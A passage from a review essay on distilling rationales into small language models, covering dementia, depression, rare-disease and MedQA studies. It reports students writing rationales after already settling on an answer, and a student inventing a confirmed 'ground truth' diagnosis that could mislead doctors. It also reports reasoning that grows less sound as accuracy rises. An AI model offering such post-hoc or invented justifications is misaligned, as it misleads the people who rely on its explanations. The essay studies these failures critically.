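| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.8% | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5% | 86.6% | 91.0% |

Selection raised accuracy in 26 of the 27 combinations of teacher, student and prompt. Two experts with psychology degrees also preferred the resulting explanations. For Mistral-7B trained on GPT-3.5's rationales, their rating for adherence to diagnostic standards rose from 1.97 to 2.73 out of 3.

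But the study never fine-tuned the students on labels alone, so the large gains over the untrained models could come entirely from the labels. Selecting explanations may also have improved those labels, because each explanation came with the teacher's own yes or no. An explanation that cites many symptoms of depression will usually follow a "yes", so choosing it may have replaced a wrong label with a right one.

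A student model could also do well by using a post's topic as a shortcut, because Song and colleagues took the posts from forums about mental disorders and from random forums. A test for this shortcut would include posts about depression by people who don't have it, such as a nurse's question about a patient. The researchers tested only accuracy and the quality of the explanations.

### Correcting mistakes on medical questions

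*MedThink* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the dementia study, uses mainly medical questions and answers. It trains a student model in two rounds. In the first, the student trains on the teacher's answers and its explanations of the medical knowledge behind them. For the second, the teacher finds the questions that the student still gets wrong and writes a correction for each, linking the knowledge to the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Its last column gives the highest score among the other training strategies.

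| Test | Before training | MedThink | Best other strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMExam (exam questions) | 22.4% | 27.3% | 49% |
| MedTiku (medical questions) | 23% | 26% | 22% |
| ChatMed (patients' questions) | 79% | 89% | 68% |
| New questions on digestive disease | 56% | 58% | 61% |

According to the abstract, MedThink did better than six other strategies on every benchmark, but the paper's results on CMExam contradict this. The headline accuracy of 56.4% on digestive disease covers 955 questions, 755 of which the student model had trained on. It answered 116 of the 200 new questions correctly, four more than before training and six fewer than the best other strategy.

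The digestive experiment is still relevant to self-generated rationales because, according to the paper, the same model, with about 7 billion parameters, was both teacher and student. A gain of four questions in 200 could easily be chance. None of the strategies is ordinary label-only training on the full dataset, so we can't tell from the results what the explanations add. The researchers measured accuracy and did not test for shortcuts.

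### When do the reasons settle the answer?

The table compares the five studies. Where a paper doesn't explicitly state the order, the table uses the order in which the paper lists the parts of the training target.

| Study | Task | Did the writer see the correct answer? | Order | Result against label-only training | Check for shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Future dementia | Yes | Both | Much worse rationale-first, similar or slightly better label-first | None |
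| Kwon and colleagues | Current Alzheimer's disease | Yes | Rationale-first | Better, without exact figures | A second set of patients, but no label-only comparison |
| Niu and colleagues | Diseases in hospital records | Yes | Label-first | F1 higher by about 0.016 | None |
| Song and colleagues | Depression in online posts | No | Label-first | Not tested | None |
| *MedThink* | Medical questions | No | Label-first | Not tested properly | None |

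Kwon and colleagues used rationales written with the answer visible and put them before the diagnosis, as in the main dementia experiment. Those two choices therefore can't explain why one study found a benefit and the other found harm. The difference in task is a more likely explanation, although the models and datasets also differed.

An exam question normally contains the facts that single out one option, because its writer had to be able to defend the answer. A good rationale can connect those facts to the answer and rule out the other options. The garage's usual task is similar, because the reasons for diagnosing an empty tank would not fit a car with a flat battery.

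Suppose the garage uses its model to predict, from only a short service history, which of the cars that run well today will break down within five years. Once a car has broken down, a mechanic can point to its high mileage and an old repair to the cooling system, and both may have contributed. But many cars with the same history are still running. The best prediction might be a 30% chance of a breakdown, whereas each training rationale gives reasons why the car was likely to fail or reasons why it wasn't.

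A rationale-first model learns to write one of these two arguments before predicting. A label-only model can learn that 30% of such cars break down, because the matching examples have mixed labels. Rationales could express the same uncertainty if their writer knew how common each piece of evidence was among cases and controls, but GPT-5.4 wrote them from one patient's record at a time, with the outcome already given.

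## What does a rationale written with the answer in view teach?

In the dementia study, GPT-5.4 was given each patient's outcome before it wrote a rationale, but the student model has to write its rationale without the outcome. Students trained on such text learn to write as if the answer were already settled. This lowers their accuracy, by a couple of points in some cases and severely in others, and telling the writing model to hide the answer does little to help. Planning the steps first has worked better, and so has training the student to avoid the worst habits, although both methods still give the writing model the answer. None of these experiments planted a misleading cue.

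### A writer who knows which detail matters

Suppose the invented garage gets a car that won't start. According to the note, the engine turns over briskly and the fuel gauge reads a quarter full, as it did 300 miles ago, but the tank is empty. A mechanic who already knows the tank is empty might write, "The gauge has not moved in 300 miles, so it is stuck. The tank is empty."

A mechanic who doesn't know the fault has more to work out. The engine turns over briskly, which rules out the battery and starter motor and leaves a lack of fuel or spark. The gauge seems to show fuel, so the spark plugs look like the likely cause until the mechanic notices that the reading hasn't changed and may be wrong. Even then the ignition could be at fault, so a careful mechanic would check the tank before deciding.

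The short explanation is true, but it never mentions the ignition or shows why its writer paid attention to the gauge. A student that learns from it practises inferring a fault from one well-chosen detail. Given a new note, the student has to choose the detail itself and may pick the wrong one, such as the frost.

As in STaR's answer-shown step, the knowing mechanic writes from $p(r \mid x, y)$, where $x$ is the note, $y$ the fault and $r$ the rationale, while the student must later write from $p(r \mid x)$. The two need not differ much in style. By Bayes' rule,

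$$p(r \mid x, y) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

A writer that followed this rule would produce the same rationales as it does unaided, but favour those that lead to the right fault, as filtering by answer does. But a language model with the answer in its prompt tends to write like someone explaining a known result, and doesn't search through the rationales it would have written unaided. For example, Kim, Luo and colleagues got short, confident responses when they put a full solution in the prompt.

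*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) tested whether a teacher works out the answer in its prompt or just accepts it. When the correct answer was replaced with a wrong one on 44 four-option science questions, the teacher gave that wrong answer 59.1% of the time, four to five times as often as a teacher with no answer in its prompt.

A student trained on rationales written with the answer in view can pick up the writer's habit of stating the answer first and justifying it afterwards. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a student trained on rationales whose writer had seen the answer with one trained on rationales whose writer hadn't. When both solved mathematics problems without seeing the answers, the first student was more likely to show this habit, while the second behaved like the untrained model. The difference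 was still 9.4 points on the 387 problems that all three models solved, so it wasn't just because one model got more problems right.

### Three measures of dependence on the answer

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents three measures of how much a rationale depends on an answer its writer could see. The answers in its experiments are whole chatbot responses, which reveal far more than a one-word diagnosis would.

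**Lexical anchoring** measures how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the rationale:

$$\frac{\sum_{w} \operatorname{idf}(w)\, \min(n_r(w), n_y(w))}{\sum_{w} \operatorname{idf}(w)\, n_y(w)}$$

The sums cover the content words $w$ that appear in the answer but not in the question. The counts $n_r(w)$ and $n_y(w)$ are how often $w$ appears in the rationale and in the answer, and $\operatorname{idf}(w)$ gives rarer words more weight. If the answer has four such words of equal weight and the rationale uses two of them, the score is 0.5.

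**Trajectory anchoring** measures how much the answer reduces a model's uncertainty about the next token of the rationale, averaged over its $T$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y, r_{<t})\big) \right]$$

$H$ is entropy, $-\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v)$, which is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Suppose the model is writing a rationale in the garage example and has reached "The engine turns over briskly, so check the". Without the fault in its prompt, it gives "fuel" 40%, "spark" 40% and "wiring" 20%, an entropy of 1.05 nats. With the fault in its prompt, it gives "fuel" 90% and the others 5% each, an entropy of 0.39 nats, so the gap at this word is 0.66. If the answer doesn't change the entropy at the next word, the average gap over the two words is 0.33.

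The gap measures only how much seeing the answer changes the model's confidence. If seeing the answer changed "spark" from 90% to 10% and "fuel" from 10% to 90%, the diagnosis would reverse, but the entropy would stay the same and the gap would be zero.

**Probabilistic anchoring** measures how much easier the rationale makes it to predict the answer. If $\ell(y \mid c)$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens in context $c$, the score is

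$$\frac{\ell(y \mid x, r) - \ell(y \mid x)}{-\ell(y \mid x)}$$

with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 as 1. For example, a rationale that raises the probability of a one-token answer from 1/8 to 1/2 removes two of the three bits of surprise, for a score of 0.67. A high score is not necessarily a fault. A sound diagnosis should also make its conclusion easy to predict, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge.

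### Why hiding the answer did not help

Peng and colleagues collected requests that people had sent to chatbots, along with responses from Qwen3-Max, a large model. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model, then wrote a rationale for each response under different instructions. The simplest instruction was to explain its reasoning. Another was not to reveal or hint at the response, and a harsher version added that any leak would be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler".

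In the table, 0 is the level of rationales written without seeing the response, and 50 is the median of the four methods. The exception is the lexical column, which averages scores computed separately for each rationale. The last row is the researchers' own method, described below.

| Instruction to the writer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
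| Hide the response | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the response, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Plan a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the word overlap between the rationale and the answer, but it made the answer a better predictor of the rationale. Peng and colleagues compare this to telling people not to think of a white bear, which makes them think of it more. In their view, a model that must avoid an answer has to keep checking its text against that answer, so the answer influences more of what it writes.

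Evasive wording could produce the same result without constant checking. A garage model that must not reveal the empty tank might write, "The engine is missing something it needs." That sentence is easier to predict for a reader who knows which word the model is avoiding. Peng and colleagues suggest ways to test their explanation inside the model, such as measuring its attention to the answer, but leave those tests to future work.

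The increase is also less certain than the comparison with the white bear suggests. Before rescaling, the average gap rose from 0.315 to 0.347, and the researchers measured it at only five points in each rationale. With Qwen3-8B, the rescaled score rose by about one point instead of five. An earlier version of the work used a different measure, but its apparent increase largely disappeared when the researchers reran the analysis with a better baseline, and they then replaced that measure with trajectory anchoring. It is much clearer that hiding the answer fails to remove its influence, because rationales written without seeing the response had a gap of only 0.023.

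### Planning the steps before writing them

Peng and colleagues' alternative, Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning, has two stages. The writer first uses the question and answer to produce a skeleton of about 6 to 12 steps. Each step has one of eight tags, such as "plan", "infer", "evaluate" or "branch", and a short description of what to do that leaves out the result, such as "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". The writer then turns the skeleton into a full rationale.

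For the car with the stuck gauge, the skeleton might be:

1. Plan: list what an engine needs in order to start.
2. Evaluate: check which of these the note confirms.
3. Branch: compare the faults that remain.
4. Evaluate: check whether each reading is reliable.
5. Infer: choose the fault that fits.

A rationale that follows this plan has to discuss the ignition, which the mechanic who knew the fault skipped. But the writer still sees the answer in both stages, so it can slant the comparison towards the fault it already knows.

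Peng and colleagues prove a limit on how much information about the answer can pass through the skeleton. The limit is three bits per step, because each tag is one of eight, plus whatever the number of steps and the descriptions reveal. This restricts meaningfully when the answer is a long response but not when it is a diagnosis, because picking one of 25 faults takes only 4.6 bits, which two tags could in principle encode. The proof also doesn't cover what the writer takes directly from the answer in the second stage. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this gap but did not test a version that removes the answer before that stage.

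The skeleton nevertheless lowered all three scores. It also lowered the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the answer, from 0.96 to 0.65. That measure would detect the reversed diagnosis that the entropy gap misses. In another check, replacing the visible answer with a different one changed the rationale's content words by 0.903 with the plain instruction and 0.856 with the skeleton, so the rationales still depended heavily on the answer.

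To find out what students learn from these rationales, the researchers had a 235-billion-parameter model write them for 100,000 requests. They also fine-tuned a copy of that model to write skeletons more reliably. The table shows results for one student, Qwen3-8B. ArenaHard contains open-ended requests, and MultiChallenge tests long conversations.

| Rationales used for training | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA | AIME 2025 |
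|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Plain explanation | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Response hidden | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Response hidden, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton first, fine-tuned writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

Skeletons gave the best scores on every test, but all the trained students did much worse in competition mathematics than the untrained model. The best skeletons recovered only about 30% of that loss. Peng and colleagues attribute the loss partly to the training requests, which contained little such mathematics. No student in the table trained on rationales written without the answer, so the results don't show how much of the loss came from writing them with the answer in view.

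A smaller experiment with 16,000 requests does compare rationales written with and without the answer in view, though only on ArenaHard. Rationales that the teacher wrote while solving the requests itself led to a score of 45.2, and plain answer-visible ones to 44.0. With another teacher and judge, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. Seeing the answer therefore seems to have lowered the score by only one or two points on open-ended requests.

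The fine-tuned skeleton writer reached 55.1 and 44.0 in the same two settings, well above the unaided rationales. Undoing the harm from seeing the answer can't explain a gain that large, so the skeletons probably also improve the rationales in other ways, such as better organisation. When the researchers mixed the skeleton into the rationale instead of completing the skeleton first, Qwen3-8B's ArenaHard score in the main experiment fell from 59.5 to 52.2.

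For the fine-tuned version, Peng and colleagues write the student's losses as $-\log p(S \mid x, y)$ for the skeleton $S$ and $-\log p(r \mid x, y, S)$ for the rationale. Both include the answer $y$ among the student's inputs, which is puzzling because the method is meant to prepare the student to reason without it.

### Copying the words "ground truth"

In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter teacher model 18,388 patient histories from published case reports, each with its correct diagnosis. The teacher explained every diagnosis, and a 1.5-billion-parameter student learned to write the explanation and then the diagnosis from the history alone. A single phrase showed how the teacher's knowledge of the diagnosis leaks into the student's rationales.

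The researchers told the teacher model not to use the diagnosis explicitly until the end, but it often referred to the diagnosis as the "ground truth". One patient was an 18-year-old with mild facial weakness, tired leg muscles and a slightly raised level of a muscle enzyme. The teacher called these classic signs of nemaline myopathy, an inherited muscle disease, and then wrote that it thought the ground truth was nemaline myopathy.

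Singh and colleagues trained one student on the raw rationales and another on a copy from which a simple program had deleted only the explicit mentions of the ground truth. In the nemaline case, the program removed one sentence but left the claim about classic signs. The filtered rationales were therefore still written with the answer in view.

| Model | Accuracy on 2,000 test cases |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 6.9% |
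| Teacher, without the diagnosis | 15.5% |
| Student, unfiltered rationales | 17.2% |
| Student, filtered rationales | 19.6% |

Only the filtered student did significantly better than the teacher. The unfiltered student mentioned a "ground truth" in 33.9% of its responses, although it had no access to one, and named the wrong disease in 89.1% of those. It then repeated the wrong disease in its final diagnosis about three quarters of the time. A doctor reading such a response might think the model had seen a confirmed test result.

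The unfiltered student was right in 20.5% of cases where it didn't use the phrase and 2.7% of cases where it used the phrase with the wrong disease. Much of this difference arises because the second group of cases was harder, although Singh and colleagues describe it as an 18-point collapse in accuracy caused by the phrase. The filtered student almost never used the phrase, but it was also less accurate on the second group, at 10.6% compared with 21.9% on the first.

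The filter added the most correct answers in the 604 cases where the unfiltered student invented a wrong ground truth. The filtered student got about 64 of these right, and the unfiltered one about 16. The filtered student also got about 19 more right among the cases without the phrase, but about 20 fewer among the 74 where the unfiltered student had named the correct disease as the ground truth. That loss may partly reflect how the 74 cases were selected, since the unfiltered student had already found the right disease in all of them.

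Filtering also reduced the student's self-corrections from 0.83 to 0.15 per response and roughly halved its expressions of uncertainty. The researchers suggest that the unfiltered student had been contradicting a ground truth it had made up. Kim, Luo and colleagues linked suppressing uncertainty to worse performance on unfamiliar problems, but this experiment was a poor test of that because every disease in the test set had also appeared in training.

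Singh and colleagues trained each student only once and did not train one on diagnoses alone, so the rationales may have contributed nothing to the gain over the teacher. The gain was also concentrated in common diseases. The filtered student scored 1.6 points below the teacher on the quarter of diseases with the fewest training cases and 12.1 points above it on the quarter with the most.

Word cues may explain much of the success on this task. A standard search method that copies the diagnosis of the most similarly worded training case was right 39.4% of the time, about twice as often as the best student. Cases of the same rare disease often share unusual symptoms, gene names and other distinctive terms. A student could therefore learn to pick a disease by matching these terms and then write an explanation for it.

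### Training away from the jumps

Deleting a phrase leaves the faulty steps of an argument in place. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) instead try to make the student less likely to imitate those steps. They distinguish two kinds of gap in a solution. Human experts leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, such as the details of solving an equation. A model that already knows the answer may force its argument to reach it. In one example, the model derives a number with an irrational part, then ignores that part to get the correct answer.

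Their method uses three copies of the same model:

- The student sees only the problem.
- The teacher also sees an expert's full solution and helps write a more detailed version of it, which becomes the training text.
- The negative reference sees the final answer, if there is one, and a list of intermediate results, without the reasoning that connects them.

The negative reference tends to jump from one known result to the next. At each token of the training text, the method pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's and pushes them away from the negative reference's:

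$$\sum_{t} \Big[ D\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t}) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x, s, r_{<t})\big) - \gamma\, D\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t}) \,\|\, p_N(\cdot \mid x, \tilde{s}, r_{<t})\big) \Big]$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $p_\theta$ is the student, $p_T$ is the teacher given the full solution $s$, and $p_N$ is the negative reference given the list of results $\tilde{s}$. The experiments set the weight $\gamma$ to 0.1, so the pull toward the teacher is much stronger than the push away from the negative reference. Training updates only the student.

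Suppose the garage's text has reached "The engine turns over briskly, so the". The teacher, which is given a mechanic's full explanation, assigns 70% to "battery" and 30% to "tank", because the next step is to rule out the battery. The negative reference is given only the fault and a few readings, and it assigns 10% to "battery" and 90% to "tank". A student trained only to match the teacher would also assign 70% to "battery". With the second term, the loss is lowest at about 77%, so the student becomes more likely than its teacher to rule out the battery first.

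Mendes and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 417 competition problems that it had failed to solve in 32 attempts each. The table compares the trained model with the untrained one. A problem counts as solved in 128 attempts if at least one attempt is correct.

| Test | One attempt: untrained | One attempt: trained | 128 attempts: untrained | 128 attempts: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8% | 6.4% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
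| BeyondAIME | 4.1% | 4.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8% | 8.8% | 51.7% | 63.3% |

The trained model solved more problems when it could try many times, but its first attempt was no more likely to be right. This improvement can still be useful in mathematics if a program can check each answer, but it wouldn't help a doctor who asks for one diagnosis.

The push away from the negative reference also accounts for only part of the gain. On BeyondAIME's 100 problems, the untrained model solved 41% in 128 attempts, a student trained only to match the teacher solved 44%, and one trained with the full method solved 46%. A student trained to imitate the negative reference solved 38.1%, less than the untrained model. This suggests that learning to jump between known results does some harm, though the differences amount to only a few problems.

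Ordinary fine-tuning on the detailed solutions scored high on the training problems but did worse than the full method on new ones. The researchers take this as a sign that those models had learned the shortcuts in the text. Training on rationales the model wrote after being shown the answer, as in STaR, made it perform worse than it had before training. On problems this hard, knowing the answer was evidently not enough for the model to write a useful argument, whereas an expert's full solution gave it steps to expand.

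The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on 669 olympiad proof problems and had to change how they generated the text. When these models saw the expert's solution, they corrected themselves less and kept referring to it despite instructions not to. The researchers therefore let the student propose each token and substituted the teacher's choice only when the teacher gave the proposal a probability below 80%. They kept only the first 256 tokens of each solution. The trained models solved about as many problems as the untrained ones with half as many tokens, again counting a problem as solved if at least one of 128 attempts was correct.

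The method did raise first-attempt accuracy on two small puzzles, from 13.5% to 20.6% on mazes and from 5.0% to 10.5% on a task about how rot spreads through a grid of oranges. The total score on a set of difficult healthcare questions stayed at 0.16. The method also did not help Llama-3.1-8B, a model that is weaker at mathematics, which solved 24% of the BeyondAIME problems in 128 attempts both before and after training.

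## Can training on rationales teach convincing but unsound explanations?

Training on rationales can make a small model's answers more accurate while making its reasoning less accurate. In the clearest experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger model's medical rationales gained almost ten points in accuracy, but the share of its reasoning steps that contained errors rose from under a third to about half. The stronger model's rationales were much sounder, so the small model did not simply copy bad reasoning.

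A rationale that is entirely true can also mislead if it had nothing to do with how the model chose its answer. Tests of whether a rationale influenced the answer give conflicting results, partly because they measure different things.

### An audit of medical reasoning

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on rationales written by DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, for MedQA, a set of four-option questions from American medical licensing exams. They kept only the rationales that reached the correct answer, which suggests that DeepSeek-V3.2 solved the questions without seeing the answers. Qwen3-8B learned to write its reasoning before its answer.

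The researchers tested the student on 1,273 new questions before and after training. It answered each question 64 times, and its most common answer counted as its choice. They also measured calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model is 90% confident about a group of questions and gets 80% of them right, the error for that group is 0.10.

To check the reasoning, they split one rationale per question into steps and showed each step separately to Kimi-K2.6, another large model, along with the question and the correct answer. Kimi labelled each step correct, wrong or uncertain. They told it to ignore tone and confidence and judge only the facts. The error rates in the table exclude the uncertain steps, about 9% of the total.

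| Measure | Before training | After training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, most common of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% | – |
| Accuracy, single most probable response | 72.9% | 76.3% | – |
| Calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 | – |
| Wrong steps, according to Kimi | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Wrong steps where both versions answered correctly | 22.1% | 37.5% | – |
| Wrong steps, according to a clinical expert | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

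The student's rationales also shortened from an average of 8.8 steps to 7.0. The number of wrong steps per question rose from about 2.4 to 3.2, while the number of correct steps fell from 5.6 to 3.2. Some of the lost steps may have been easy ones, such as restating the patient's symptoms. Dropping those would raise the share of wrong steps even if the student's medical knowledge had not changed, but it would not increase their number.

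Filtering by answer would not have removed the problem. On the 784 questions where the examined rationales from both versions reached the correct answer, the trained student's still contained many more errors. These errors had not prevented a correct answer, just as the garage's model could name the empty tank despite its mistake about the starter motor.

Jiang and colleagues did not train a student on its own rationales, but their figures are relevant to that method. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered all 784 of those questions correctly, yet Kimi labeled 22.1% of its steps wrong. If those labels are about right, a model trained on its own successful rationales, as in STaR, would learn from text in which roughly a fifth of the steps were false.

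### How the answers improved

Taking the most common of 64 answers can turn a small change in the answers into a large change in the result. Suppose a car has an empty tank, and the garage asks its model about that car 64 times. The model says "flat battery" 30 times, "empty tank" 28 times and "worn starter motor" six times. If training moves six of the answers from the battery to the tank, the share of correct answers rises by only 9 percentage points, but the final diagnosis changes from wrong to right.

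The results on MedQA were similar. The share of correct answers across all samples rose from 71.4% to 76.2%, about half as much as the accuracy of the most common answer did. Training corrected the final answer to 159 questions and made it wrong for 40. In 123 of the 159, the correct option had already been the student's second most common answer. The untrained student had never given the correct option for 48 questions, and training corrected only seven of them.

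Part of this pattern would appear after almost any retraining, because accuracy on questions a model already gets right can only stay the same or fall. But the student's failure on questions it had never answered correctly supports Jiang and colleagues' interpretation that it mainly learned to choose better among options it was already considering. It could do this without learning much new medicine.

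Writing a sound rationale takes much more knowledge than choosing an option. With four options, an answer carries at most two bits of information, and many different explanations can lead to the same letter. Suppose a mechanic writes, "This engine needs 45 pounds of fuel pressure and has 12, so the pump has failed." A student model that doesn't know the specification can still learn that such explanations contain a precise figure. For a different engine, it may invent a figure and state it just as firmly. Its diagnosis could still be right, because low fuel pressure often means a failed pump.

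Jiang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a capable student learns the form of an expert's reasoning without the knowledge to fill it in correctly. They did not test this directly, and they acknowledge that they have not found the full cause. Some support comes from a second student, which they trained on rationales from a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy rose to only 78.8%, and its share of wrong steps rose to 41.1%. Compared with the stronger teacher, the weaker one produced less than half of the accuracy gain and about half of the increase in wrong steps.

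When the researchers also sorted the steps by function, those that proposed or compared possible diagnoses worsened most, with the error rate rising from 31.1% to 61.8%. This would be especially worrying in a diagnostic model, but Kimi had been given the correct answer and may have marked reasonable alternatives as wrong because they turned out not to be the diagnosis. When Kimi graded these steps without the answer, the error rate rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, and chance could explain the increase. The evidence that comparing diagnoses worsens more than other kinds of reasoning is therefore weak.

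### Could the judge be at fault?

A model that labels another model's reasoning can make systematic mistakes. For instance, the untrained student often wrote numbered outlines and the trained one wrote smoother prose, so the format might have affected Kimi's labels. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison in several ways, mostly on the first 500 questions.

| How the researchers checked the steps | Wrong before training | Wrong after training |
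|---|---|---|
| Main comparison, all questions | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Writing styles swapped | 26.1% | 47.7% |
| Correct answer hidden from Kimi | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Text divided into groups of sentences | 60.1% | 77.5% |
| Text divided every fixed number of words | 59.1% | 77.3% |
| GLM-4-32B as judge, told to ignore style | 9.7% | 17.3% |
| GLM-4-32B as judge, not told to ignore style | 11.6% | 26.0% |
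| Hunyuan-A13B as judge, told to ignore style | 18.2% | 26.0% |

The researchers swapped the styles by having Kimi rewrite the untrained student's steps as fluent prose and the trained student's as numbered outlines. The gap between the two students hardly changed. Kimi also checked that the content had stayed the same and then judged the result, so an error in its medical knowledge would affect every stage. Style does influence some judges, though. GLM found a gap almost twice as large when it wasn't told to ignore style.

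The error rate rose after training in every comparison, but its level depended heavily on the judge. The trained student's error rate was 50.3% with Kimi as the judge and 17.3% with GLM. GLM and Hunyuan left between 52% and 76% of the steps unlabelled. If all the unlabelled steps were correct, the increase would be only 1.6 points for GLM and 0.25 for Hunyuan. On the steps they both labelled, they agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Jiang and colleagues therefore do not claim that half of the student's steps are false, and rely instead on the comparison before and after training.

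The expert's review is the only check that does not depend on a language model. One clinician labelled 150 steps without knowing which model wrote them, and the researchers weighted the results to match the full set. The clinician found more errors after training than before, but the sample was small. If each of the three models contributed 50 steps, the 13-point increase would have a standard error of about 9 points. The student's rationales were much less reliable than the teacher's, and chance can't easily explain that 38-point gap. Kimi marked 17.3% of the teacher's steps as wrong and the clinician only 2.4%, so Kimi was probably too strict, at least with the teacher.

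A reader would have had trouble noticing the change, because cautious words such as "may" were about as common as before, unlike in the self-distilled models that lost their expressions of doubt. Both before and after training, a step with a cautious word was 23 to 25 points more likely to be wrong than one without. A reader could therefore still use these words to find the weaker steps within a rationale, but not to tell that the whole rationale had become less reliable.

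The student's internal activations contained roughly the same information about errors after training as before. A simple classifier using them identified wrong steps with a ROC-AUC of 0.83 before training and 0.82 after. The classifier relied partly on each step's position, since later steps were more often wrong. When the researchers shuffled the labels within each question, it still scored about 0.60.

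### Where the pattern held and where it did not

Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with other students and subjects. The first five rows of the table show results on the first 500 MedQA questions, with one rationale per question. The next two rows show how the MedQA-trained Qwen3-8B did on other medical questions. For mathematics (GSM8K) and grade-school science (ARC-Challenge), they trained separate Qwen3-8B students on rationales about those subjects.

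| Student and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong steps before | Wrong steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% | 76.6% | 31.0% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 80.8% | 31.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% | 84.2% | 22.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 73.6% | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B on MedMCQA | 59.6% | 59.4% | 32.2% | 49.5% |
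| Qwen3-8B on MedBullets5 | 53.4% | 57.4% | 65.5% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B on GSM8K | 92.4% | 92.6% | 6.7% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B on ARC-Challenge | 92.6% | 94.6% | 9.2% | 8.6% |

The two larger Qwen students, both above the size limit for a small model, showed the same pattern in a milder form. This is consistent with the errors coming from missing knowledge, since larger models usually have more medical knowledge. On MedMCQA, the reasoning got worse without any gain in accuracy, so the decline does not depend on the student learning to pick better answers.

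Mistral-7B seems to be an exception. It started with much less knowledge, and Jiang and colleagues think the training taught it basic skills that improved both its answers and its reasoning. But Kimi left 14.9% of Mistral's steps unlabeled after training, compared with 0.1% before. If we count those steps as wrong, the error rate is about 57% both before and after training. The researchers also had more trouble dividing Mistral's text into steps. It is safer to conclude only that its reasoning did not clearly get worse.

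The researchers do not count the increase in wrong steps on GSM8K as a repetition of the medical result, because the teacher's steps were wrong more often than the student's were before training (8.8% versus 6.7%). The student may have copied a worse example. But its rationales ended up with more errors than the teacher's, and its error rate rose by about the same proportion as in medicine. The share of the student's steps that Kimi left unlabeled as uncertain also rose, from 0.7% before training to 13.5% after. Mathematics therefore looks like a weaker case of the same problem, without the rise in accuracy seen in medicine.

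Results on ARC-Challenge show no clear change in either direction. The student model could already answer most of the questions correctly, and a short explanation of grade-school science makes few claims that could be false. In medicine, an explanation covers symptoms, mechanisms and competing diseases, and checking only the final answer leaves most of those claims untested.

### Does the answer depend on the written reasons?

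Kimi and the clinician judged whether the student's steps were true, but not whether its answers depended on them. Jiang and colleagues tested for this dependence in their medical student model by cutting its rationales short. They had the model write a complete rationale, then gave it the question and the words "The answer is", with none of the steps, and measured the probability of each option. They repeated this, adding one step at a time. If the model gives the same answer without any of its reasoning, it probably did not need to write that reasoning.

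| Probability of the answer that the student eventually gave | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Lowest point during the reasoning | 0.69 | 0.49 |

The trained student was less committed to an answer at the start and wavered more while it reasoned. It settled on its final answer slightly later, after an average of 1.69 steps instead of 1.35. Jiang and colleagues conclude that it was not simply choosing an answer and then adding reasons to support it.

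The results show that training didn't strengthen this tendency, but it may still have been present. Before writing anything, the trained student already gave its eventual answer a probability of 64%, compared with 25% for an undecided model. It then usually settled on an answer within the first two steps. Some early commitment is harmless, because a model can recognise an easy case at once and explain it correctly afterwards. But in many rationales, most of the steps probably came after the student had settled on its answer.

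Another method is to put a mistake into the rationale and let the model continue. In the garage, a tester could change "The engine turns over briskly, so the battery is fine" to "The engine turns over slowly, so the battery is flat". If the model still names the empty tank, that sentence had little influence on its answer. The result can be hard to interpret, though, because a model that checks its rationale against the note might reject the altered sentence. A model that always follows its own text would count as faithful, but it would also be easy to mislead, as the path-finding models were.

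### Hints that the model does not mention

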